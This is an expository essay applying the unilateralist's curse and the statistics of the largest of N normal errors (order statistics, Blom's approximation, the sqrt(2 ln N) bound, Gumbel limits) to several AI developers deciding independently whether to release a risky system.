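# The most optimistic of many noisy AI risk estimates

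## The model: many developers, one risk, separate errors

When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, and each relies on its own imperfect estimate of the step's value, someone takes it more often than would be best. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this pattern the unilateralist's curse and gave a small mathematical model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty technologically advanced nations could each cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs, and the planet cools. Developers of advanced AI are in a similar position when several of them can release a system that might cause a catastrophe.

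Suppose three developers are considering the same release, and all agree that it would be worth making if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. Developer 1 estimates the chance at 20%, Developer 2 at 12% and Developer 3 at 1.5%. Developers 1 and 2 hold back, but Developer 3 releases. A majority vote would have prevented the release by two to one, and so would a rule based on the average of the three estimates (about 11%) or the median (12%). But each developer decides alone, and holding back doesn't stop anyone else. Adding a fourth developer with a cautious estimate wouldn't prevent the release either, because one estimate below 2% is enough for it to happen.

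### Agents, true value and error

The model has $N$ agents, each able to undertake an initiative alone. The initiative has a true value $V^*$, which is positive if it would do good on balance, negative if it would do harm, and the same whoever acts. Each agent sees only an estimate of this value, $V^*+d$, where $d$ is a random error independent of the other agents' errors. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

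Take an initiative whose true value is −1. An agent goes ahead with it by mistake only if its error is larger than +1. Write $F(d)$ for the probability that an error is no larger than $d$; then the chance that one given agent makes the mistake is $p = 1-F(-V^*)$. For the initiative not to happen, all $N$ agents have to avoid the mistake, which has probability $F(-V^*)^N$. So somebody acts wrongly with probability

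$$P = 1-F(-V^*)^N.$$

Bostrom and colleagues found that this problem is already large for groups of four or five. But a good initiative fails to happen only if every agent undervalues it enough to refrain, so extra agents make that less likely.

The winner's curse in auctions has the same structure. Every bidder estimates what the item is worth and the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner often pays too much. Unlike bidders, who want a good purchase for themselves, the agents in this model want what is good for everyone.

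Selfishness plays no part in the model, and no agent needs to be reckless or biased. Each agent is as likely to undervalue the initiative as to overvalue it, and the bias towards action appears only in the group. In the blog post *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an organisation that politicises the subject of digital minds on its own has the same goals as everybody else and is not especially prone to error. An endnote in the earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats ordinary optimism bias as a separate problem, because if the typical estimate is too optimistic, even a lone agent may well go wrong.

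There is a useful contrast with Condorcet's jury theorem, the old result on why groups can judge better than individuals. If errors are independent, the average estimate of a larger group tends to lie closer to the truth. The highest estimate in that same group tends to lie further above it. Which of these facts matters depends on who gets to decide, and when any one agent can act, the highest estimate decides. (Where every agent holds a veto the signs reverse, and the most pessimistic estimate can block a good initiative.)

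Real developers also earn money and prestige from releases, so their private interests can conflict with the common good. The model leaves this out and measures only the part of the problem that would remain if every developer had the best of motives. It also leaves out racing, which some writers also call the unilateralist's curse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for an incentive to move first. If a developer fears catastrophe and thinks its rival is less careful, then the worse it believes the catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to get there first. This incentive would exist even if everyone's estimates were perfect.

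### From value to a risk threshold

For an AI release the uncertain quantity is most easily put as a probability of catastrophe, $r$. Let $B$ be the benefit if all goes well and $L$ the loss if it does not. The expected value of releasing is $(1-r)B - rL$, and this is positive exactly when

$$r < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold. With $B=1$ and $L=49$, it is 1/50, or 2%, as in the example above. As a check, fifty releases that each carry a 2% risk would produce on average 49 successes worth 1 each and one catastrophe with a loss of 49, for a net value of zero.

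Medicine uses the same algebra. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the rule that Pauker and Kassirer derived for patients with an uncertain diagnosis. Under this rule, a doctor treats if the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The release rule is the same except that a developer acts when the probability is below the threshold. Both rules assume that the value of each outcome does not change with the probability.

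Any such threshold implies how much worse one mistake is than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a paper on clinical statistics, interprets a 5% threshold for treatment as the view that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating needlessly. Similarly, a developer with a 2% threshold holds that a catastrophic release is 49 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

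The 2% is illustrative, but it has a precedent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set his "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction he would accept in exchange for continued AI development, at 2%. Aaronson's figure covers the whole enterprise. Häggström warns against applying it separately to each new model, because the risk accumulates and extinction becomes more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. (With an independent 2% risk per release, this happens at the 35th.) Anyone who thinks the loss of everyone alive is more than 49 times as bad as the benefit is good will want a threshold below 2%.

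We have to measure both $B$ and $L$ against what happens if nobody acts. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that delay leaves humanity exposed to background dangers that a superintelligent system might have removed. A developer that takes those dangers seriously will assign a larger value to $B$ and accept a higher threshold.

### Noise, and why it needs log-odds

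The usual measure of the errors' size is their standard deviation, written $\sigma$, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average error. It is roughly the size of a typical error. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of errors fall within one $\sigma$ of the average and about 95% within two. About one error in six is more than one $\sigma$ from the average on the optimistic side, and about one in 44 is more than two $\sigma$ from it. A standard normal error has average 0 and $\sigma=1$.

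Normally distributed errors can't sensibly be added to a raw probability. If the true risk is 5% and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about one developer in six will estimate a risk below zero, which is meaningless. Percentage points are also a poor way to compare small risks, because one extra point barely changes a risk of 50% but doubles a risk of 1%.

Log-odds solve both problems. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, so that a 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

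$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50% has log-odds 0, 10% has −2.20, 2% has −3.89 and 0.1% has −6.91. Log-odds can take any value, so an estimate stays between 0 and 1 after an error of any size is added. A shift of one unit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.72. If the true risk is 10% and $\sigma$ is 1, an optimistic error of one $\sigma$ gives an estimate of 3.9% and a pessimistic error of the same size gives 23%.

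Log-odds are a standard scale for forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents averaging in log-odds as perhaps the most natural way to understand a common method for combining experts' probabilities. Averaging the estimates of Developers 1 to 3 this way gives 7.4%, again well above the line. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a family of models in which forecasters "measure" a true probability, often in log-odds, with errors that average zero.

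Throughout, an optimistic error counts as positive. It makes the release look safer and so lowers the estimated log-odds, which is why a minus sign appears in the formula for developer $i$'s estimate:

$$\ell_i = \ell^* - \sigma z_i,$$

where $\ell^*$ is the true log-odds and $z_i$ is a standard normal error. If the true risk in the opening example is 10% and $\sigma=1$, the three developers look like this:

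| Developer | Estimated risk | Log-odds | Optimistic error, in $\sigma$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −1.39 | −0.81 | hold back |
| 2 | 12% | −1.99 | −0.20 | hold back |
| 3 | 1.5% | −4.18 | +1.99 | release |

Two of the three developers overestimated the risk, neither by much. Developer 3 underestimated it by a larger amount, but the error is not extraordinary, since about one estimate in 43 would be at least that optimistic.

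The threshold of 2% sits at −3.89, which is 1.69 below the truth. An error therefore has to exceed 1.69$\sigma$ before its holder acts. This is the distance to threshold,

$$t = \frac{\ell^* - \ln(B/L)}{\sigma},$$

and a lone developer gets past it 4.5% of the time. The translation back to the model of Bostrom and colleagues is exact: put $V^*=-t$, let $F$ be the standard normal distribution, and their formulas hold as they stand.

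### What the model takes for granted

The calculation rests on five assumptions, and each of them is doing some work.

- All developers face one shared step, with the same true risk whoever takes it. Separate releases of different systems would each need their own calculation.
- Their estimates are equally noisy: one $\sigma$ for everybody, with errors that average zero.
- The errors are independent, so that knowing one developer's mistake would reveal nothing about another's.
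- Thresholds are equal, because all developers put the same values on $B$ and $L$.
- No developer makes any allowance for the possibility that its own estimate is the most optimistic of the lot, although Bostrom and colleagues show that a rational agent would demand more before acting.

Satopää and colleagues criticize models built this way. They argue that a "true" probability is philosophically contentious, and that even someone who accepts the idea will find it hard to believe that forecasters observe this probability with independent noise. At best, one has to imagine that they all apply the same procedures to the same data and make many small mistakes. The objection to true probability is less serious, because one can read the true risk as the figure an ideal forecaster would give without changing the arithmetic. Satopää and colleagues mention this reading themselves. It matters for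 AI because, as Häggström notes, there are no reliable estimates of the probability of catastrophe to check anyone's figure against.

Independence is harder to defend. Satopää and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, so each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The best joint estimate is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. Nobody can tell from the two stated probabilities alone how much information the forecasters share, and the same is true of three developers' risk estimates. Bostrom and colleagues concede in an endnote to their working paper that real agents are likely to have information that is not independent, different starting beliefs, and some doubt about how many other agents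 there are.

Other researchers have nevertheless put log-odds to practical use. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* ("logit" is another word for log-odds), Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used a simple model of how experts estimate probabilities to build a formula for combining forecasts, and drew on data from over 1,300 experts. Their work supports using the log-odds scale more than it supports assuming independent errors.

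### How far out, and whether over the line

An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a sorted sample. The three errors in the table, sorted, are −0.81, −0.20 and +1.99. The largest order statistic, +1.99, belongs to the developer that acts. The average of the largest error over many such groups, in units of $\sigma$, is $e(N)$. It depends only on the number of developers, so we can multiply it by $\sigma$ to get the expected error of the most optimistic estimate without knowing the true risk or the threshold.

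The crossing probability, the chance that at least one estimate passes the threshold, depends on $t$ as well as $N$, and therefore on how dangerous the step really is. If the true risk is 20%, the same log-odds error of +1.99 gives Developer 3 an estimate of 3.3%, and it does not release. If the true risk is 3%, an error of 0.42$\sigma$ is enough to pass the threshold, and a third of all estimates are at least that optimistic. A developer may still act when $e(N)$ is smaller than $t$, because $e(N)$ is an average and the largest error in a particular group can be well above it.

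## The exact size of the most optimistic error

In the opening example, the most optimistic of three developers underestimated the risk by 1.99σ. To tell whether that was bad luck or typical for three developers, we need the distribution of the largest of $N$ independent errors.

### The distribution of the largest error

From here on, errors are in units of $\sigma$, so each one is a standard normal draw. $F(x)$ is still the probability that one error is no larger than $x$. The density $f(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$:

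$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}.$$

The largest of $N$ errors is no larger than $x$ exactly when all $N$ errors are no larger than $x$. Because the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{largest}\le x)=F(x)^N.$$

A single developer has an 84% chance of an error below +1. The chance that five developers all have errors below +1 is $0.841^5$, or 42%. For ten developers it is 18%, and for twenty it is 3%. With $x=1.99$ and $N=3$, the formula gives 93%, so the example was mostly bad luck, since the largest of three errors reaches +1.99 in only about one group in fifteen.

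The density of the largest error is the slope of $F(x)^N$:

$$N\,F(x)^{N-1}f(x).$$

Each factor has a plain meaning. Any of the $N$ developers could be the most optimistic, $f(x)$ is the density of that developer's error at $x$, and $F(x)^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the others fall below it. To get the mean, we weight every possible value $x$ by this density and add up:

$$e(N)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,F(x)^{N-1}f(x)\,dx.$$

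### Two and three developers by hand

For two developers the integral is $2\int x\,F(x)f(x)\,dx$. The bell curve has the convenient property that $f'(x)=-x f(x)$, so $-f(x)$ is an antiderivative of $x f(x)$. Integration by parts then moves the derivative onto $F$, whose slope is $f$, and the boundary term vanishes at both ends:

$$e(2)=2\int f(x)^2\,dx=\frac{1}{\pi}\int e^{-x^2}dx=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.564.$$

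Sarwate and qquito (2009) work through this calculation in a newsgroup thread. You can also check the result without integrating by parts. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two errors has mean zero, so $e(2)$ must be half the expected distance. The difference between two independent errors is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2$, and a normal variable is on average 0.798 standard deviations from its mean. The expected distance is therefore 1.128, and $e(2)$ is half of that, 0.564.

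With three developers, integration by parts gives $6\int F(x)f(x)^2\,dx$. Now $f(x)^2$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, while $F(x)$ and $F(-x)$ always add up to 1. So we can replace $F(x)$ by its average, ½, which leaves three times the integral from the two-developer case:

$$e(3)=3\int f(x)^2\,dx=\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.846.$$

The third developer therefore adds exactly half as much to the expected largest error as the second did. The symmetry trick fails at $N=4$ because $F(x)^2$ and $F(-x)^2$ don't add up to a constant. The integral still has a closed form for four and five developers, which includes an arcsine. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) explains that the integral generally has to be computed numerically for more than five.

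*Expected Value of Order Statistics for Random Sample from Standard Normal Distribution*, a page from the R statistics package EnvStats, describes a simple method of numerical integration. It evaluates $x$ times the density at steps of 0.025 from −9 to 9, adds up the results and multiplies by 0.025. The method is accurate to at least seven decimals and gives 1.538753 for ten developers. As a rough check, the page also reports a simulation of 10,000 groups of ten, which gave 1.544 with a 95% interval from 1.533 to 1.556.

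### The values

| Developers, $N$ | Expected largest error, $e(N)$ | Standard deviation of the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.267 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 0.35 |

The essayist Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists $e(N)$ to ten decimals for every $N$ up to 200. The value for 1,000 is a separate calculation from the same integral. To use the table, multiply by $\sigma$. If the developers' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, the most optimistic of ten is on average $0.5\times1.539=0.77$ log-odds units too low. (What this means as a percentage of risk depends on the true risk.)

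The expected largest error, $e(N)$, grows by less with each added developer. Going from one developer to two adds 0.564, going from five to six adds 0.104, and the hundredth developer adds less than 0.004. With ten developers, the expected largest error is already nearly half of what it is with a thousand. For large $N$, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, although *Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions for the mean* recommends against using that expression to estimate $e(N)$ at ordinary sample sizes.

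The last column shows how far a single group can be from the average. For two developers we can work it out by hand. The squares of two standard normal errors add up to 2 on average, and by symmetry the larger and the smaller error contribute equally, so the mean square of the larger one is 1. Subtracting the square of its mean leaves a variance of $1-1/\pi=0.68$, and the square root of that is 0.83. For larger groups there is a fitted formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

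$$\text{SD}\approx 0.5675-0.4205\arctan\!\big(0.5556\,[\ln(\ln N)-0.9148]\big).$$

The largest optimistic error among five developers varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.67 around a mean of 1.16. In nine out of ten groups of five, it is between +0.12 and +2.32. In one group out of 32, all five developers overestimate the risk, so even the most optimistic of them is too pessimistic. With a hundred developers, the nine-in-ten range is +1.89 to +3.28, so a large optimistic error is close to certain. The distribution is also skewed to the right, because the largest error is more likely to be far above its typical value than equally far below it. For five developers, its median, which solves $F(x)^5=\tfrac12$, is 1.13, a little under the mean.

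For a handful of developers, the expected size of the most optimistic error depends surprisingly little on whether the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose they were uniform, equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits, as in the first case in Watkins's online note on sample maximums. For the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected largest of five errors is 1.155$\sigma$ if they are uniform and 1.163$\sigma$ if they are normal. For a hundred developers, the values are much further apart, at 1.70$\sigma$ and 2.51$\sigma$, because uniform errors cannot exceed 1.73$\sigma$ and normal errors have no limit.

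For independent errors of any shape with the same $\sigma$ for everyone, the expected largest error can't exceed

$$\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{2N-1}}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Gwern lists the expression among upper bounds and finds it inaccurate for normal errors, which is true when $N$ is large. At $N=5$ it equals 1.33, so even the worst possible distribution would raise the expected error only 15% above the normal value. At $N=100$ it is 7.02, almost three times the normal value. The objection that real errors aren't normal therefore matters little for a calculation about five developers but could matter a lot for one about a hundred.

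### Where the tables come from

Statisticians had these numbers long before laptops. Harter (1961) traces the subject back to Galton and Pearson, who in 1902 studied the gap between neighbours in a ranked sample. In 1925 Tippett published a seven-decimal table of $F(x)^N$, the probability that the largest member of a sample of size $N$ lies below $x$, for samples of up to 1,000.

Tippett's paper also tabulated the mean range, the average distance between the smallest and largest values in a sample. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the smallest error is on average as far below zero as the largest is above it. The mean range is therefore twice $e(N)$, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) uses this relation to compute the mean range. For ten developers, Cook's later post gives a mean range of 3.078, half of which is the 1.539 in the table.

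Later work mostly computed the same values to more decimal places. *Numerical Computation of Low Moments of Order Statistics from a Normal Population*, Rosser's 1951 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, used IBM machines to compute the means for samples of up to twenty. For larger samples, Rosser still took the largest value from Tippett. His method worked outwards from the middle of the ranked sample, so it first needed results for many smaller samples, and it lost precision at the extremes. *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) gave the means to ten decimals, again for samples of up to twenty.

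### Blom's approximation

Anyone with a spreadsheet can closely approximate the exact values without integration by finding which percentile of the bell curve the largest error typically occupies and looking up the value at that percentile.

If we replace each error by its percentile, the result is a random point between 0 and 1. On average, $N$ random points cut that interval into $N+1$ equal pieces, so the highest point has a mean of exactly $N/(N+1)$. For five developers this is 5/6, and the corresponding point on the bell curve is 0.967. But the exact answer is 1.163. The guess is too low because the bell curve's tail is thin: near the top, a small step up in percentile corresponds to a large step in error, so the draws above 5/6 add more to the mean than the draws below it take away. (Gwern includes this guess among his upper bounds, but it is below the exact value for every group of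 two or more in the table.)

In 1958 Blom proposed a slightly higher percentile:

$$e(N)\approx F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-0.375}{N+0.25}\right),$$

where $F^{-1}$ turns a percentile back into an error. Six developers make an easy example. The fraction is $5.625/6.25=0.9$, the 90th percentile of the bell curve is 1.282, and the exact value is 1.267.

| $N$ | Blom | Exact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
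| 2 | 0.589 | 0.564 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.846 | +0.023 |
| 5 | 1.180 | 1.163 | +0.017 |
| 10 | 1.547 | 1.539 | +0.008 |
| 20 | 1.868 | 1.867 | +0.001 |
| 50 | 2.243 | 2.249 | −0.006 |
| 100 | 2.499 | 2.508 | −0.009 |
| 1,000 | 3.227 | 3.241 | −0.014 |

The approximation is slightly too high for small groups, almost exact near 20 developers, and slightly too low for larger groups. EnvStats describes it as accurate to the second decimal from $N=9$ upwards. This slightly overstates its accuracy for the largest error, where the difference passes 0.01 somewhere between 100 and 200 developers. For larger groups, Gwern recommends Elfving's correction, which replaces Blom's 3/8 (the 0.375 in the formula) with $\pi/8$ and gives 2.509 at $N=100$. Blom's constant is more accurate below 48 developers.

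*Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) starts from the median instead. The median of the largest error is $F^{-1}(0.5^{1/N})$, and the paper replaces 0.5 with 0.5264 to approximate the mean. Gwern compared this formula with simulations for up to 1,000 draws and found it about 0.02σ too low on average.

These differences don't matter for AI developers, because an error of 0.02 in $e(N)$ is small compared with the uncertainty about $\sigma$, the factor that multiplies $e(N)$.

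### Unbiased estimates, biased maximum

Each developer's error in the model averages zero, yet the most optimistic error averages well above zero. Both are true because the most optimistic developer is identified only after the errors are known, and can be a different developer each time.

Follow one particular developer in a group of five through many separate decisions. It is the most optimistic of the group in a fifth of them, and in those its error averages +1.163. In the remaining four fifths its error averages −0.291. The two parts cancel exactly:

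$$\tfrac15(1.163)+\tfrac45(-0.291)=0.$$

This developer's estimates are unbiased overall, but those that are the lowest in their group are much too low on average, by the same amount for every developer. These lowest estimates determine the outcome. Better calibration of individual developers wouldn't remove the effect, since the model already assumes that each of them is right on average. Only a smaller $\sigma$ or a smaller $N$ would shrink it.

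We can now quantify the earlier contrast with Condorcet's jury theorem. The error of the average estimate has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.45 for five developers, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. For the same numbers of developers, the expected largest error rises from 1.16 to 1.54 to 2.51. Averaging more estimates reduces the error because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. The maximum depends only on the largest error, so adding a developer can only leave it unchanged or raise it.

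So if ten developers pooled their estimates, the pooled estimate would typically be wrong by about a third of $\sigma$, in either direction. If each developer acts on its own estimate instead, the most optimistic estimate is the one that matters, and it is wrong by about one and a half $\sigma$ on average, nearly always on the optimistic side.

### The second most optimistic developer

It also matters whether the most optimistic developer stands alone or has others close behind. We can find the expected gap between the top two errors from the $e(N)$ values alone. Take $N$ developers and remove one at random. With probability $1/N$ this removes the most optimistic one, and the largest error drops to the second largest. Otherwise nothing changes at the top. So $e(N-1)$ is lower than $e(N)$ by $1/N$ of the gap, which means that

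$$\text{gap}=N\,[\,e(N)-e(N-1)\,].$$

For five developers this is $5\times(1.163-1.029)$, or 0.67. A University of Washington table gives the largest and second-largest values separately for groups of up to 39 and agrees. (Its largest value for a group of three, .34628, is a misprint for .84628.)

| $N$ | Largest error | Second largest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.846 | 0 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.495 | 0.668 |
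| 10 | 1.539 | 1.001 | 0.537 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 1.408 | 0.460 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 1.855 | 0.394 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 2.148 | 0.359 |

The expected gap between the most optimistic developer and the second is wider than the gaps nearer the middle. Among ten developers, it is 0.54, compared with 0.35 between the second and third and 0.25 between the middle two. In the opening example the gap was 2.19, more than twice the expected gap for three developers, so Developer 3 was unusually far from the next most optimistic developer.

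As the group grows, the most optimistic developer's estimate gets further from the truth but closer to the second most optimistic estimate. If the most optimistic of ten developers is persuaded to hold back, the expected largest error among the rest is 1.00, a fall of 0.54. Persuading a randomly chosen developer instead would reduce the expected largest error by a tenth as much, 0.05, because nine times out of ten the most optimistic developer would remain. With twenty developers, even after the most optimistic one drops out, the next has an expected error of 1.41, which is larger than that of the most optimistic of five.

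## Where the square root of 2 ln N comes from and how well it fits

The integral for $e(N)$ produces one value at a time and gives no hint of why the tenth developer matters so much less than the second. A short formula does. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected largest of $N$ errors is never more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

$\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ is nearly right when $N is enormous, but it is much too high for any plausible number of AI developers, although its growth from one group size to the next is about right.

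### The upper bound

The proof replaces the maximum with a sum of exponentials, because a sum is easier to average. (We write the exponential function as exp to distinguish it from $e(N)$.) Exponentials grow so fast that the sum is often not much bigger than its largest term.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the developers' errors, each normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $M$ be the largest. Pick any positive number $s$, whose best value we can choose at the end. Then $\exp(sM)$ is the largest of the $N$ numbers $\exp(sx_i)$. All of them are positive, so it can't exceed their sum:

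$$\exp(sM)\le\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(sx_i).$$

Now average both sides over many groups of developers. For a single normal error, the average of $\exp(sx)$ is $\exp(s^2\sigma^2/2)$. To see why, multiply $\exp(sx)$ by the bell curve and complete the square in the exponent:

$$sx-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{s^2\sigma^2}{2}-\frac{(x-s\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The last term belongs to a bell curve that has moved to the right. Its area is still 1, which leaves only the factor $\exp(s^2\sigma^2/2)$. The sum has $N$ such terms, so with $E$ for "average",

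$$E[\exp(sM)]\le N\exp(s^2\sigma^2/2).$$

Jensen's inequality gets us from here to the average of $M$ itself. For a curve that bends upwards, the value at the average is never more than the average of the values. (The average of exp(0) and exp(2) is 4.19, while exp(1) is only 2.72.) So $\exp(sE[M])$ is no larger than the left-hand side above. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives

$$E[M]\le\frac{\ln N}{s}+\frac{s\sigma^2}{2}.$$

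This inequality holds for every positive $s$, so we want the $s$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. With ten developers and $\sigma=1$, $s=1$ gives 2.80 and $s=4$ gives 2.58. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$. At that value, each of the two terms equals $\sigma\sqrt{(\ln N)/2}$, so their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, or 2.15 for the ten developers. An appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains the same argument in a slightly different order.

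Both inequalities loosen the bound. For ten developers, it is 0.61 above the exact value of 1.54. About a quarter of that excess comes from replacing the maximum with the sum. The rest comes from Jensen's inequality, because the largest error varies widely from group to group and an average of exponentials gives far too much weight to the rare very large ones.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, a point also made in *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023), a set of lecture slides. The proof never multiplies probabilities, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the errors depend on one another. So the bound still holds for developers who have read the same papers and made the same mistakes. It also holds if some developers' estimates are noisier than others, provided that $\sigma$ is the largest of their standard deviations.

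Because the bound is so general, it is loose in some cases. If all ten developers made the same error, the expected largest error would be zero, but the formula would still give 2.15. Independent errors are at the opposite extreme, and *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) notes that they become the worst case for the expected maximum as $N$ grows.

### The height that one error in N passes

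So far the largest error could still be far below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. To see that it gets close for large $N$, we ask at what height $b$ we should expect exactly one of the $N$ errors to lie above it. (Errors are in units of $\sigma$ again.) That height satisfies

$$N\,[1-F(b)]=1.$$

For ten developers, $b$ is the 90th percentile of the bell curve, 1.28, and for a hundred it is the 99th, 2.33. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them exceeds $b$ is $1-(1-1/N)^N$. This is 65% for ten developers and 63% for a hundred, and it never falls below $1-1/\exp(1)$, about 63%. So the largest error exceeds $b$ in most groups.

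For a formula we need the tail of the bell curve. Nobel uses a standard pair of bounds, which hold for every $h>0$:

$$\Big(\frac1h-\frac1{h^3}\Big)f(h)\;\le\;1-F(h)\;\le\;\frac{f(h)}{h}.$$

At $h=2$ the bounds are 0.020 and 0.027, around a true value of 0.0228. At $h=3$ they are 0.0013 and 0.0015, around 0.00135. (The slides print 0.0016 and 0.0022 for $h=3$, which must be a slip, since the true value is below both.) High up, $f(h)/h$ is therefore a good stand-in for the tail. Setting $N f(b)/b=1$ and taking logarithms gives

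$$b^2=2\ln N-2\ln b-\ln 2\pi.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term on the right outgrows the others, and $b$ approaches $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ in proportion.

A small change turns this into a proof for independent errors. If we set a height 1% below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, the expected number of errors above it is roughly $N^{0.02}$ divided by a multiple of $\sqrt{\ln N}$, which grows without limit. The chance that no error gets that high is at most exp of minus that expected number, so it tends to 0. The same argument works for any other percentage. Together with the upper bound, this means the ratio of $e(N)$ to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ tends to 1.

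It does so very slowly. At the 1% margin, the expected number of errors above the line doesn't reach one until $N$, the number of developers, is about $10^{85}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

There is also a floor for small groups. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* quotes a result by Kamath (2015) that, for independent normal errors, the expected largest is at least

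$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}}{\sqrt{\pi\ln 2}}\approx 0.68\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

For two developers the lower bound equals the exact value, $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, and for ten it gives 1.03$\sigma$. The upper bound is $1.41\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$. The exact value lies between these two multiples of $\sqrt{\ln N}$ at every group size, so $\sqrt{\ln N}$ describes the growth correctly even for small groups, and only the multiplier is uncertain.

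The height $b$ also leads to a tighter upper bound that allows any kind of dependence. The largest error can't exceed $b$ by more than the sum of all the individual excesses over $b$. Averaging this gives an inequality that *Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions for the mean* takes from Lai and Robbins (1976). For normal errors, the bound is $N f(b)$, the number of developers times the value of the bell curve at $b$. This is 1.76 for ten developers and 2.67 for a hundred, compared with exact values of 1.54 and 2.51.

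### The next terms

We can improve on $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ by returning to the equation for $b^2$ and putting the first approximation into the small term. Replacing $2\ln b$ by $\ln(2\ln N)$ gives

$$b^2\approx 2\ln N-\ln\ln N-\ln 4\pi.$$

The square root of this is, to a good approximation,

$$b\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}-\frac{\ln\ln N+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}.$$

This is still the height that one error in $N$ exceeds on average, and the average of the largest error is a little higher. We can find out how much higher by raising the line from $b$ to $b+x/\sqrt{2\ln N}$. In this part of the bell curve, that multiplies the chance of an error above the line by about $\exp(-x)$, so the expected number of errors above it goes from 1 to about $\exp(-x)$. If there are many independent developers and each has only a small chance of an error above a line, the chance that none of them has one is close to $\exp(-\tau)$,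 where $\tau$ is the expected number who do. The largest error therefore stays below the raised line with probability close to $\exp(-\exp(-x))$.

The Gumbel distribution is the one in which a value no larger than $x$ has probability exactly $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. Its mean is Euler's constant, 0.577. One unit of $x$ corresponds to $1/\sqrt{2\ln N}$ units of error, and so the corrected formula is

$$e(N)\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}-\frac{\ln\ln N+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}+\frac{0.577}{\sqrt{2\ln N}}.$$

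For ten developers this is 2.146 − 0.784 + 0.269 = 1.63. For a hundred it is 3.035 − 0.669 + 0.190 = 2.56.

The Gumbel distribution also explains the spread of the largest error. Its standard deviation is 1.28, so the standard deviation of the largest error should be about $1.28/\sqrt{2\ln N}$. That gives 0.60 for ten developers and 0.42 for a hundred, close to the exact values of 0.59 and 0.43.

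Fisher and Tippett first studied the limiting forms in 1928, three years after Tippett's table, according to Ma and Tian's *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes* (2025). Gnedenko established exactly when each limit applies in 1943, and Cramér derived explicit constants for the normal case in 1946.

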